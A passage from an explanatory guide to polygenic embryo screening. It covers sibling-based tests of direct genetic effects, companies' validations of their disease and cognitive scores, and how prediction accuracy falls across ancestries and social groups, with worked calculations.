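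Parents' genes can also act on a child through the home, which is known as genetic nurture. A mother with variants that helped her stay in school may read more to her children, and they benefit whether or not they inherited those variants. Let η be the effect of each parent's score through the home:

trait = δ × child's score + η × mother's score + η × father's score + everything else

A child's score has a correlation of 0.5 with each parent's, so the effect estimated by comparing unrelated children (β) includes the effect of the child's own score (δ) plus half of each parent's contribution (η). That gives β = δ + ½η + ½η = δ + η. If δ is 0.20 and η is 0.10, β is 0.30, and a third of the apparent effect comes from the parents, whose contribution is the same for every embryo they have.

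Variants that a parent carries but did not pass on can't act inside the child, so researchers can use them to look for this effect. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier studies had found that such variants predicted how far children went in school, but not their height or body mass index (BMI). This doesn't prove nurture, since stratification can produce the same pattern. One passage of Gusev's guide, *A molecular genetics perspective on the heritability of human behavior*, is headed "Indirect effects: neither 'effects' nor 'indirect'".

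Finally, people tend to have children with partners who resemble them (assortative mating). Say a height score includes variant A on chromosome 1 but misses variant B on chromosome 7. Tall people with A often have children with tall people who carry B, so people with A also have B more often than chance would predict. Among strangers, A therefore predicts some of B's effect as well as its own. Within a family, chromosomes 1 and 7 pass to each child independently, so a sibling who inherits A is no more likely to inherit B.

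*Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this inflation that applies once the mating pattern has been stable for generations: β = δ / (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two parents' genetic values for the trait. If r is 0.1, β is about 11% larger than δ.

Couples' actual scores suggest that education is a special case. In *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared partners' scores in about 2,500 British couples. For height, the scores had a correlation of 0.106, close to the 0.087 expected if people choose partners of similar height. For education, the correlation was 0.175, but matching on years of schooling would produce only 0.031. Adjusting for both schooling and ancestry reduced the correlation from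 0.175 to 0.091. Couples must therefore be matching on something else that the education score also tracks. Okbay and colleagues speculate that it may be where people lived when they met.

β can also be smaller than δ. Tan and colleagues found signs of this in the GWAS results for ten traits, including ADHD, eczema and cognitive performance. A plausible cause is who volunteers for research. If educated people are likelier to sign up, a volunteer with a low education score probably has some other advantage, such as a supportive school. This makes the score look less important among volunteers than it is in the population.

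### The sibling-difference regression

The simplest within-family test compares pairs of siblings. Orchid's *Using Genetic Risk Scores to compare disease risk within families* sets out the regression:

Y₁ − Y₂ = δ(X₁ − X₂) + ε

Here Y₁ and Y₂ are the siblings' trait values, X₁ and X₂ are their scores, and ε is everything else that makes their traits differ. The parents' income, region and genes contribute equally to Y₁ and Y₂, so they cancel in the subtraction.

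A toy example with three families shows how this works. Each person's trait is 0.2 times their score plus the effect of their home.

| Family | Effect of the home | Siblings' scores | Siblings' traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | −1.5 and −0.5 | −0.6 and −0.4 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.1 and 0.1 |
| C | +0.3 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

Fitting one line through all six people gives a slope of 0.42. Within every family, though, the sibling whose score is one unit higher has a trait value only 0.2 units higher, so δ is 0.2. The remaining 0.22 comes from the homes, which happen to be better in the families with high scores.

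The cancellation fails if one sibling's genes affect the other sibling, for example if a sister's genes make her more studious and she helps her brother with his homework. Okbay and colleagues note that estimates of such effects are small for the traits studied so far.

### Controlling for the parents, and why it resembles an experiment

Researchers who have the parents' DNA can put the parents' scores into the regression instead:

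Y = δX + α₁X_mother + α₂X_father + ε

The equation compares children whose parents have the same scores. Because each parent passes on a random half of their genome, the child's score is the average of the parents' scores plus a random amount. If the parents score +1.0 and +0.4, their children will average +0.7, and a child who scores +1.3 got the extra 0.6 by chance.

In a drug trial, a coin flip decides who gets the drug, so the two groups do not differ systematically in wealth or background. Between siblings, chance decides who gets the higher score, regardless of the family's income, region or the parents' choice of partner. If the siblings with higher scores turn out taller, the genes they inherited must be responsible. *Overcoming attenuation bias in regressions using polygenic indices* adds the condition that a child's genotype is random only once the parents' genotypes are taken into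 account.

The comparison between siblings is not quite equivalent to a trial. Sotoudeh and colleagues point out that a child inherits neighbouring variants on a chromosome together, so an effect attributed to one variant may come from its neighbour. This does not harm prediction, because embryos also inherit the two together. The researchers also note that parents differ in how many variants they carry in two versions. Families with many such variants influence the result more, so it may not hold equally for everyone.

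The main practical problem is missing parental genotypes. UK Biobank has only about 22,000 sibling pairs and even fewer parent-child pairs. In *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects*, the geneticist Alexander Young and his colleagues inferred the parents' genotypes from the siblings'. For example, if one sibling has two copies of a DNA letter at some position and the other has none, each parent must have exactly one. Other combinations give only probabilities, but Tan and colleagues estimate that the method increases effective sample size by up to a third. Orchid uses Young's software, snipar, for its tests.

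### From the δ/β ratio to R²

When both the trait and the score are measured in standard deviations, β is the correlation between them and β² is R². The share of R² that remains in a within-family test is therefore (δ/β)², so a modest drop in the ratio can remove much of the accuracy.

Okbay and colleagues' education score had an average R² of 13.3% in two American samples, and a δ/β ratio of 0.556 in European family data. Putting the two together:

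1. β = √0.133 = 0.365
2. δ = 0.556 × 0.365 = 0.203
3. δ² = 0.041, or 4.1%
4. 4.1% / 13.3% = 31%

A ratio of 0.56 therefore leaves about 31% of R², so a company that advertised the 13% would be claiming more than three times the accuracy that comes from a person's own genes.

The 4.1% is a share of the variation in the whole population, and a regression on sibling differences usually gives a different R². If r is now the correlation between siblings' traits, the R² for sibling differences is about δ² / (2(1 − r)). This equals δ² at r = 0.5, but for the education score it is only 2.9% at r = 0.3 and 5.1% at r = 0.6. *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* reports simulations in which the sibling R² was too high or too low, depending on how much environment the siblings shared. δ and β are therefore better figures to ask a seller for than a "sibling R²".

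### What researchers found between 2019 and 2025

Selzam and colleagues studied eight outcomes in up to 2,366 pairs of fraternal twins from a long-running study in England and Wales. The outcomes were height, BMI, self-rated health, intelligence, exam results at 16, neuroticism, ADHD symptoms and schizophrenia symptoms. The researchers split each twin's score into the pair's average and that twin's distance from it, which let them estimate a between-family effect and a within-family effect.

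Selzam and colleagues found that differences between twins' scores predicted differences in height, BMI, intelligence, exam results and ADHD symptoms. For intelligence and exam results, but not the other traits, the effect was on average 60% larger between families than within them. Much of this gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for the parents' education and jobs, which suggests that family circumstances caused a good part of it.

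The 60% overstates the loss a buyer should expect because it compares the within-family effect with the between-family effect, not with β. Under random mating, about three-quarters of a score's variance lies between the averages of sibling pairs, and the rest lies within pairs. β is therefore about 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.45 times the within-family effect, for a δ/β ratio of about 0.69. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* analyzed 3,306 pairs from the same twin study. About half of the predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families, and the loss was smaller for height and BMI.

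For diseases, the natural test is whether the ill sibling has the higher score when only one sibling is ill. Lello, Raben and Hsu (2020), in *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, ran this test in UK Biobank as part of a study of 26 predictors, using siblings they had set aside before training. For comparison, they ran the same test on unrelated pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

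| Condition | Sibling pairs | Patient has the higher score, siblings | Patient has the higher score, unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 6,931 | 62.7% | 64.5% |
| High cholesterol | 4,291 | 59.6% | 63.2% |
| Hypothyroidism | 2,031 | 65.8% | 69.9% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1,594 | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| Breast cancer | 583 | 58.5% | 58.6% |

Most of the accuracy remained when the predictors were tested between siblings. Cognitive traits were again the exception, and *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* lists Lello and colleagues among several teams that found between-family effects on them. Lello and colleagues also report that the predictors pick out the ill sibling 70% to 90% of the time when one sibling has a very high score and the other a normal one, but such pairs are rare. For type 2 diabetes, only 37 of the 1,594 pairs had one sibling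 in roughly the top 2.5% of scores and the other in the normal range. Genomic Prediction, which sells embryo tests, is one of the two affiliations on Lello and colleagues' paper.

Okbay and colleagues had far more data. They built an education score from a GWAS of about 3 million people, most of them customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, whose staff are among the co-authors. They tested it on about 53,000 people with siblings and 3,500 with both parents in the data, from UK Biobank, Scotland and Sweden. They estimated a δ/β ratio of 0.556, with a standard error of only 0.020. An earlier study in Iceland put the surviving share of R² at 49%, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.70.

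Height, BMI and cognitive performance scores kept much more of their effect, with ratios from 0.82 to 0.96. When Okbay and colleagues used the education score to predict 22 other traits, including health measures, it lost about as much of its effect as it did when predicting education, with an average ratio of 0.588. A seller who adds education data to a disease score may therefore raise its accuracy more among strangers than among siblings. Okbay and colleagues did not have enough families to test diseases.

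All of these studies tested finished scores. In *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) ran the GWAS itself within families, using 178,086 siblings from 19 cohorts. Variants had smaller estimated effects within families for seven of the 25 traits: height, smoking, cognitive ability, years of education, symptoms of depression, number of children and age at first birth.

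Tan and colleagues have since revised some of those findings. They ran a family GWAS of 34 traits in 17 cohorts, controlling for parents' genotypes and using snipar to fill in missing ones. They used only variants whose genotypes they could infer with very high confidence, and they suspect that Howe and colleagues' looser standard affected the earlier results. For cognitive performance, Howe and colleagues had estimated that common variants account for 24% of the variation in ordinary GWAS data but only 14% within families. Tan and colleagues found about 19% in both. For education, their estimate dropped from around 14% in ordinary GWAS data to 7% within families, and for depression from 8.2% to 2.5%.

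Tan and colleagues also found that the effects from an ordinary GWAS were not perfectly correlated with direct effects for 27 of the 30 traits they analysed in detail. The main cause is probably stratification that principal components fail to remove. Confounding unrelated to direct effects accounted for about 11% of the variance in the GWAS effects for height and 10% for BMI, but 48% for education and 59% for depressive symptoms. These figures cover the whole genome, where most variants have no effect, and Tan and colleagues expect much less confounding in the variants with the strongest associations.

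A company could avoid confounded weights by training only on direct effects, but for now its score would be less accurate because family data are scarce. Tan and colleagues' education score built from direct effects had an R² of 1.8%, compared with 5.3% for a score built from the same cohorts in the ordinary way. The direct-effect score lost less accuracy within families than the ordinary score did. Tan and colleagues suggest that scores combining both kinds of data may soon compare siblings better than ordinary scores do.

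### The companies' disease scores

Companies now run sibling tests themselves. In August 2025, Herasight reported in *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* that 16 of its 17 disease scores were as accurate within families as among unrelated people. Two months later, Nucleus reported in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* that eight of its nine Origin scores performed about as well among siblings from 18,840 families as in the population.

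The results agree with each other and with Lello and colleagues, and they make sense because the genetics of type 1 diabetes has less to do with schooling and social class than the genetics of exam results does. But the companies also have good reason to look for this result. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, is a co-author of its preprint. Herasight's staff wrote most of its preprint, together with Alexander Young, the last-named author on both the Okbay and the Tan papers. His involvement makes it more likely that Herasight ran the test properly, but it also means that a leading academic expert on sibling tests is not a neutral judge of this one.

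Finding no drop is also weaker evidence when few siblings have the disease. Lello and colleagues had 583 sibling pairs for breast cancer, and the patient had the higher score in 58.5% of them, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54.5% to 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, so a loss of a quarter of the score's effect would be hard to detect. Orchid acknowledges that confidence intervals from sibling comparisons are wide, especially for diseases. A good report should therefore give δ/β with its confidence interval for each disease, and a seller should be able to say how many pairs would have been enough to detect a drop.

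These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that confounding affects most GWASs. Confounding pushes β above δ only when the training and test groups share it. For example, if Finnish geography gives a variant the wrong weight, that error is just noise in British test subjects, who don't share the geography, and it lowers β and δ together. A ratio near 1 is therefore good evidence that the accuracy figure is not inflated, but the weights may still be partly wrong.

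### Herasight's cognitive score

A sibling test matters most for IQ, because IQ prediction has a history of confounding and many buyers want it. Herasight published a test of its cognitive score in 2026. The company had trained the score mainly on UK Biobank data, leaving out every UK Biobank sibling. It had also left out education data, because scores built on them lose much of their accuracy within families. It then tested the score on siblings in UK Biobank and in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which follows American children. All the siblings tested were of European ancestry, and the score was less accurate in American children from most other ancestry groups.

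| | UK Biobank | ABCD, ages 9–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling pairs | 4,642 | 736 |
| β | 0.406 | 0.380 |
| δ | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| δ/β | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Standard error of δ/β | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The UK Biobank result is more informative than the ABCD result because its 95% interval for δ/β runs from about 0.78 to 0.97, whereas the ABCD interval runs from about 0.70 to above 1. Herasight also analysed the UK Biobank siblings with snipar, which gave 0.85. A model based on eight cognitive tests, covering about 36,000 people, gave about 0.84. Herasight's figures thus imply that roughly 70% to 77% of R² remains between siblings, slightly more than the 68% implied by Okbay and colleagues' older score. Herasight argues that its δ is, if anything, too low because of the kind of people who volunteer. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

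Everyone who wrote up the test works for Herasight and holds equity in it, and the company paid for the work. It also kept the score's weights and full method secret. One of the three peer reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless it included these details. The editors accepted it without them, but noted that outsiders could not independently verify the accuracy figures. As a partial substitute, Herasight ran an analysis that other researchers could repeat. It built a second score from public GWAS results, again excluding the siblings, and reported that its conclusions held for that score too.

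Herasight also found that, in UK Biobank, a sibling one standard deviation higher on the score had about 0.15 standard deviations more education and 0.10 more family income, but was no happier and no more satisfied at work. It then looked for unwanted side effects in 20 psychological traits, including autistic traits and ADHD symptoms, and found almost only favourable associations. However, that search compared unrelated children, so the associations may partly reflect family background.

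### Correcting for an unreliable test

The IQ test in UK Biobank has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so a person's result depends partly on luck. Herasight corrected for this, which raised δ from 0.355 to 0.456.

The correction assumes that a test result is ability plus random error. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in results that comes from ability. Herasight took ρ from a study in which people sat the same test twice, and their two results had a correlation of 0.607. Random error has nothing to do with anyone's DNA, so it adds to the spread of the results without adding to their relationship with the score. To estimate the correlation with ability itself, Herasight divides by the square root of ρ:

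- √0.607 = 0.779
- δ: 0.355 / 0.779 = 0.456
- β: 0.406 / 0.779 = 0.521

The δ/β ratio stays at 0.88 because both numbers grow by the same factor. R² changes a great deal, though. The same score and the same siblings now support four different figures:

| | Test results | Ability, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Among unrelated people (β²) | 16% | 27% |
| Through a person's own genes (δ²) | 13% | 21% |

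The correction is legitimate, and the corrected figure is arguably the right one for parents, who care about a child's ability rather than how the child would do on one short test. But it can mislead in comparisons between companies, because one company's corrected figure will look far better than another's uncorrected one even if their polygenic scores are equally good.

The corrected figure also depends on ρ. When Herasight estimated reliability from about 30,000 UK Biobank volunteers who had taken the test more than once, it got 0.647, which would give a δ of 0.441. The model based on eight tests gave a δ of 0.439. Both are close to 0.456, which suggests that the correction isn't producing an odd result. Herasight also ran simulations in which it added random error to a made-up trait, and the formula recovered the true correlation. But the simulations can't show whether the error in real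 tests is random. Some people may have a knack for that kind of question that carries over from one sitting to the next, and the retest method counts it as ability.

### Heritability in 500,000 sibling pairs, and two critics

*Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs*, published by Loïc Yengo, Peter Visscher and colleagues in October 2026, is the largest sibling study so far. It used data from 23andMe to estimate heritability rather than test a score. Siblings share about half their DNA on average, but the share differs from pair to pair. Among the twins in Selzam and colleagues' study, it ranged from 36% to 62%. If pairs who share more DNA are also more alike in a trait, the trait is heritable. Family background cannot produce this pattern, because chance determines how much DNA a pair shares.

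The study gives a rough ceiling for any polygenic score, because a score cannot account for more of the variation within families than genes do. It does not test any company's score. It also leaves out education and cognitive ability, the traits with the most at stake. In *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability* (2026), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer attributes their absence to "ethical restrictions". He takes these to be 23andMe's policy, which he thinks is foolish. He reports that four of the 14 traits included were not significantly heritable by the paper's own standards: birth weight, number of children, physical activity and handedness.

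More broadly, Turkheimer thinks twin studies overestimated the heritability of behaviour by about a factor of two. He thinks polygenic scores for behaviour fall well short of even the lower estimates and are useful only as statistical tools in research. He does not give figures for any particular score, so it's hard to say whether he would say the same of a score with a δ² of 13% for a short cognitive test. His argument does not apply to height or type 2 diabetes. For IQ, the practical question is how many points a couple could expect to gain, which depends on the number of embryos as well as on δ.

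Gusev's criticism applies even to a perfect sibling test. In his guide, he describes direct effects as "still environmentally specific". Sotoudeh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which siblings with higher polygenic scores for education tended to move to better-off neighbourhoods as adults, which in turn affected their BMI. A sibling test correctly counts that as a direct effect of the score on BMI, but the effect worked through housing and neighbourhoods as they were when those siblings grew up. An embryo chosen today will be an adult in the 2040s, when a δ estimated in middle-aged and older Britons may not apply. In *What are we learning from the genes of siblings?*, Gusev praises the new family studies but warns that they need even larger samples than ordinary GWASs do and that siblings are hard to recruit.

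### How much survives, by trait

The size of the loss depends mostly on how closely a trait is tied to schooling and social position.

| Trait | Tested by | δ/β | Share of R² that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational attainment | Okbay and colleagues | 0.56 | 31% |
| Cognitive ability | Okbay and colleagues | 0.82 | 68% |
| Cognitive ability | Herasight | 0.88 | 77% |
| Height | Okbay and colleagues | 0.91 | 83% |
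| BMI | Okbay and colleagues | 0.96 | 93% |

Common physical diseases probably belong near the bottom of the table. The disease tests by Herasight, Nucleus, and Lello and colleagues all support this, but all three teams had ties to a company that sells embryo tests. An independent academic group could settle this for Origin fairly cheaply, because Nucleus has published the weights.

The evidence is weaker for depression. Tan and colleagues' within-family estimate of its heritability from common variants was less than a third of the ordinary estimate, and the standard error was large enough that the true value could be close to zero. A buyer should not assume that a depression score performs like a diabetes score.

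These studies include no sibling test for many of the other traits on sale, such as acne, baldness and longevity. Nucleus also sells a score for left-handedness, but handedness was one of the four traits for which Yengo and colleagues could not show that genes made any difference in the 500,000 sibling pairs.

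## Testing the score in people of other ancestries

Herasight and Nucleus tested their IQ scores on siblings of European ancestry, and people of other ancestries make up less than 14% of all GWAS participants. A Korean or Nigerian couple therefore can't assume that a score will rank their embryos as well as the company's sibling test implies.

A score's portability is how well it keeps its accuracy in people unlike those it was built on. Researchers usually report it as relative accuracy, the score's R² in the new group divided by its R² in Europeans. If a score accounts for 10% of the variation in a trait among Europeans and 4% among East Asians, its relative accuracy in East Asians is 40%. Researchers sort people into these groups by comparing their DNA with that of reference populations, so the labels describe genetic similarity, not nationality or race.

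### Why accuracy falls with genetic distance

A GWAS usually gives weight to markers, variants that sit near the one that acts on the trait (the causal variant). A marker can stand in for the causal variant because of linkage disequilibrium (LD), the tendency of two nearby variants to occur together more often than chance would predict. Chromosomes exchange pieces in every generation, which gradually breaks up these pairs, so populations with separate histories have kept different pairs.

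Here is an invented marker in two groups, counted on 100 chromosomes from each:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and causal variant | 45 | 30 |
| Marker only | 5 | 20 |
| Causal variant only | 5 | 20 |
| Neither | 45 | 30 |

In Group 1, 90% of chromosomes with the marker also have the causal variant, compared with 10% of those without it. If the causal variant adds 1 mm to height, a GWAS in Group 1 gives the marker a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 mm. In Group 2 the percentages are 60% and 40%, so the marker predicts only 0.2 mm of extra height there, and a score with Group 1's weights overstates the marker's effect fourfold.

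The marker also captures less of the variation in Group 2. Its correlation with the causal variant is 0.8 in Group 1 and 0.2 in Group 2. The square of that correlation, r², is the share of the causal variant's contribution that the marker captures, which is 64% in Group 1 and 4% in Group 2. Real differences are often smaller. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a marker whose r² falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which reduces the variation it explains by a quarter.

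Allele frequencies also affect accuracy. A variant with frequency p contributes to the variation in a trait in proportion to 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a frequency of 50% and 0.095 for a frequency of 5%. A variant with those frequencies in Europe and East Asia respectively therefore contributes about a fifth as much in East Asia. The problem is harder to fix when a variant is rare in the GWAS population, because it gets a noisy weight or none, however important it is elsewhere. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023) reports that adding more diverse GWAS data helped most with haemoglobin and white blood cell count. Both traits depend on variants with large effects that are more common in people of African ancestry, including some in genes that influence sickle cell anaemia.

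The causal variants can also have different effects in different groups, and the environment can change how much genes matter. Wang, Guo and colleagues combine all of this in a formula:

relative accuracy ≈ ρ² × (h₂² / h₁²) × (LD and frequency factor)

Here ρ is the correlation between the variants' effects in the two groups, and h₁² and h₂² are the trait's heritability in the training group and the new one. If ρ is 0.9, heritability is 80% as high in the new group, and the last factor is 0.77, then the score keeps about 50% of its R² (0.9² × 0.8 × 0.77).

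One simulation used the real genotypes of about 350,000 UK Biobank volunteers and gave every causal variant the same effect in everyone. Scores trained on people of European ancestry kept only about 91% of their R² in South Asian volunteers, 77% in East Asian volunteers and 46% in volunteers of African ancestry. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even when a trait's causal variants have the same effects in every ancestry.

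### How much accuracy survives, by ancestry and trait

*Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test, covering 52 health-related, behavioural and social traits. Each score used about 2.9 million variants, with weights from European GWASs that excluded the people tested. Those people came from UK Biobank and the Health and Retirement Study, which follows older Americans.

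The preprint's abstract gives average figures of 24% for African, 37% for East Asian and 51% for South Asian ancestries. A hurried reader could take these for losses, but they are the shares of R² that the scores keep. The detailed UK Biobank results differ a little from the abstract:

| Ancestry | R² kept (abstract) | R² kept (UK Biobank) | R² kept if only LD and frequencies differed | Share of the loss that LD and frequencies explain |
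|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 24% | 28% | 36% | 82% |
| East Asian | 37% | 31% | 79% | 34% |
| South Asian | 51% | 54% | 87% | 25% |

The last column is the predicted loss divided by the actual loss, averaged over traits. For East Asian ancestry, the formula predicts a 21% loss, and the actual loss for the UK Biobank scores was 69%. Dividing 21 by 69 gives 30%, close to the reported 34%.

For people of African ancestry, most of the loss in accuracy comes from differences in linkage disequilibrium (LD) and allele frequencies, which larger African GWASs could in principle correct. For height, the difference in heritability explained nearly all of the rest. For people of Asian ancestries, most of the loss has other causes, and Alemu and colleagues suggest lower heritability or different genetic effects. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, for example, LD and allele frequencies explained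 less than 10% of the loss in either Asian group. The East Asian results are uncertain, though, because they are based on only 2,216 people from UK Biobank.

How much accuracy a score keeps depends as much on the type of trait as on the ancestry. Scores for blood measurements such as cholesterol kept 36% of their R² in African, 62% in East Asian and 65% in South Asian ancestries. Scores for cognition and education kept 12%, 15% and 43% in the same three groups. Psychiatric scores appeared to keep 88% in African ancestry, but the confidence interval was from below zero to 192%, and in the American data they kept only 8%. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) found that European-based scores for smoking and similar traits kept 36% in American ancestries, a label that covers many Latinos, and 3.8% in African ancestries.

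Herasight's cognitive score did better than the averages for cognition and education. In the ABCD study, the score kept 66% of its effect (β) in 1,491 African American children, 59% in 136 East Asian American children and 89% in 1,985 Hispanic children. These percentages need squaring to be comparable with the table above. In African American children, the score kept 0.66² = 44% of its R², with a 95% interval from about 27% to 64%. A European β of about 0.38 would become 0.25, and an R² of 14% would become 6%.

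Some of the gap between 44% and 12% is probably real. Herasight left education data out of its score, and many African Americans have some European ancestry, which would help a European-trained score. But the company measured retention across the whole population, so the result does not show how much of the effect remains between African American siblings.

Alemu and colleagues also tested whether weights from family-based GWASs transfer better across ancestries, using Tan and colleagues' direct-effect weights for 24 traits. The clearest gain was for BMI in people of African ancestry, where the family-based score kept 34% of its R² and the ordinary score kept 5%. Gains for three other trait-ancestry pairs were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. For the remaining pairs, the two scores did not differ significantly, although the family-based scores tended to keep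 slightly more of their R².

A family-based score can keep a larger share of its accuracy in other ancestries and still be less accurate there, because it starts from a much lower R². In people of African ancestry, 19 of the 24 family-based scores had no detectable predictive accuracy. The preprint also cites a study of two American cohorts that found no improvement from family-based weights, even for BMI.

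### What more diverse training data achieves

The obvious remedy is to include more people of other ancestries in the GWAS. Smit and colleagues (*Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course*, 2025) did this with genetic data from up to 5.1 million people. They built five scores, one for each major ancestry group, then used UK Biobank volunteers of each ancestry to find the best mix of the five for that group.

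The mixed score explained 17.6% of the variation in BMI among Europeans in UK Biobank and 16% among East Asian Americans. It explained 5.1% among African Americans in one biobank and 6.3% in another, and 2.2% among rural Ugandans. Among UK Biobank volunteers of African ancestry, it explained 2.6 times as much variation as a score trained only on people of African ancestry. But the African GWAS had at most 239,000 participants, most of them African American, compared with 3.64 million Europeans.

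"African ancestry" is also too broad a label for one set of weights. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* reports that accuracy differs as much between populations within Africa as between continental groups outside it. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* (2026) describes seven scores trained on different groups and tested on 3,180 people from a Malawian cohort. The score trained on southern Africans, the genetically closest group, did best, but it accounted for only 0.11% of the variation in kidney function (p = 0.037). If all seven scores were useless and independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value this low is about 23%.

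The choice of software matters less than the data. *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* (2026) compares seven methods and finds that a larger discovery sample improved prediction in other ancestries. GBLUP and PRS-CSx did best for BMI and height in South Asians and in Europeans from outside Britain. The test group of 6,179 people of African ancestry was too small to show clearly which method was best.

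### Differences within one ancestry group

A score can lose accuracy without any change in ancestry. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, worked only with people whom UK Biobank classes as White British, and split them by sex, age and social status. They measured accuracy as the R² that a score adds to the other information in the model:

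- A blood pressure score was 1.15 times as accurate in women as in men, although the GWAS had equal numbers of both. When the GWAS included only women, the ratio rose to 1.35.
- A BMI score was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest quarter of volunteers as in the oldest.
- A score for years of schooling was twice as accurate in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived.

The last gap is as large as the average loss that earlier researchers reported for East Asians. More varied environments in some groups can't explain these results on their own, because heritability was not lower in the groups where the trait varied more. The variants' effects had a correlation close to 1 across groups, but were larger in the groups where prediction was more accurate.

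Mostafavi and colleagues chose these three traits because earlier work hinted at such differences, so the results don't show how common the problem is. Schooling is also a difficult case because it helps determine an adult's social status, so sorting people by status narrows the range of schooling within each group. Later data suggest a smaller gap for BMI. The score from Smit and colleagues explained 18.8% of the variation in BMI among Europeans aged 50 or under and 17.0% among older ones, but splitting people at 50 gives a weaker contrast than comparing the youngest and oldest quarters.

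This matters to embryo buyers because people who can pay for IVF and a $50,000 test are rarely from the most deprived quarter. Herasight looked for a similar pattern in its cognitive score among about 5,000 European American children and found that the score's effect did not vary significantly with family income, parents' education or family conflict. That is reassuring for IQ in one country, and other companies could run the same check.

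### Genetic distance and the individual customer

People's ancestry varies continuously, so some researchers replace group labels with each person's genetic distance from the training sample. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, found a correlation of −0.95 between distance and accuracy, averaged across 84 traits. Among people of European ancestry in Los Angeles, scores were 14% less accurate for the tenth furthest from the British training sample than for the closest tenth. Scores were about as accurate for the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino Americans as for the furthest tenth of people of European ancestry.

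Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, point out that such work measures how uncertain a prediction is expected to be. They instead compared predictions with people's measurements. They ran GWASs of 15 traits in 336,923 White British volunteers and tested the scores on 69,500 others. For height, R² within groups of 278 people fell almost steadily as genetic distance increased, but distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in the size of individual errors. The Townsend index, a measure of deprivation, explained a similarly small share, and it explained more than genetic distance did for most of the traits.

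The 0.51% figure is weaker evidence against genetic distance than it appears. Suppose a score explains 30% of the variation in a trait in half of a population and none in the other half. If the errors follow bell curves, knowing which half a person belongs to explains only about 1.5% of the variation in squared errors, because most of each error comes from luck and other factors the score leaves out. Genetic distance can therefore be useful for estimating how accurate a score is for a group, even if it is little help in estimating the error in one customer's prediction. The comparison with deprivation is more informative because the same limit applies to both measures.

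Accuracy doesn't decline smoothly with genetic distance for every trait. For white blood cell count, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that R² fell to nearly zero at a short genetic distance. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, 31.7% of the score's markers had the opposite effect when they re-estimated the weights in the genetically closer part of the test sample, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a blood fat. They suspect that natural selection on the immune system has changed these effects quickly. Scores for weight and body fat were most accurate at intermediate distances.

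The choice of metric can even reverse the trend. For type 2 diabetes, they classed people as high-risk if their scores were above the 75th percentile of the GWAS sample. They then measured precision, the share of high-risk people who had the disease, and recall, the share of people with the disease whom the score had put in the high-risk group. Precision stayed roughly constant at medium and large distances, while recall generally rised with distance far from the GWAS sample. An invented example shows how a useless score can produce this pattern:

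| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the disease | 100 | 160 |
| High-risk people | 250 | 500 |
| High-risk people with the disease | 40 | 80 |
| Precision | 16% | 16% |
| Recall | 40% | 50% |
| Expected number with the disease among as many people picked at random | 25 | 80 |

Recall is higher in Group B only because more people there score above the cutoff. The score does no better there than picking 500 people at random. A company that reports only recall for a poorly covered group could make its score look better in that group than in Europeans.

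### Models that treat ancestry as a continuum

The simplest way to use continuous ancestry is to add principal components to the prediction. Wang, Sofer and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height*, did this for 11,856 Latinos in the United States with varying proportions of European, Indigenous American and African ancestry. Adding the components to a European-trained score raised R² by about 0.05, compared with 0.01 in British volunteers. Most of this gain would not help a couple choose an embryo, because the components mainly add information about average height differences between people of different ancestries, and sibling embryos have nearly the same ancestry.

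A more ambitious approach lets a variant's effect change gradually with ancestry. In *Bridging ancestry gaps in genomic risk prediction with tabular foundation models*, Das and Cui (2026) started with TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from a table of labelled examples without retraining for each new task. They trained it further on 190 artificial tasks in which variants' effects drifted across ancestries. They gave it only examples from people of European ancestry and tested it on people of all ancestries in All of Us, an American research programme. For four heart and blood vessel conditions, its performance fell less with genetic distance than that of elastic net, a standard linear method.

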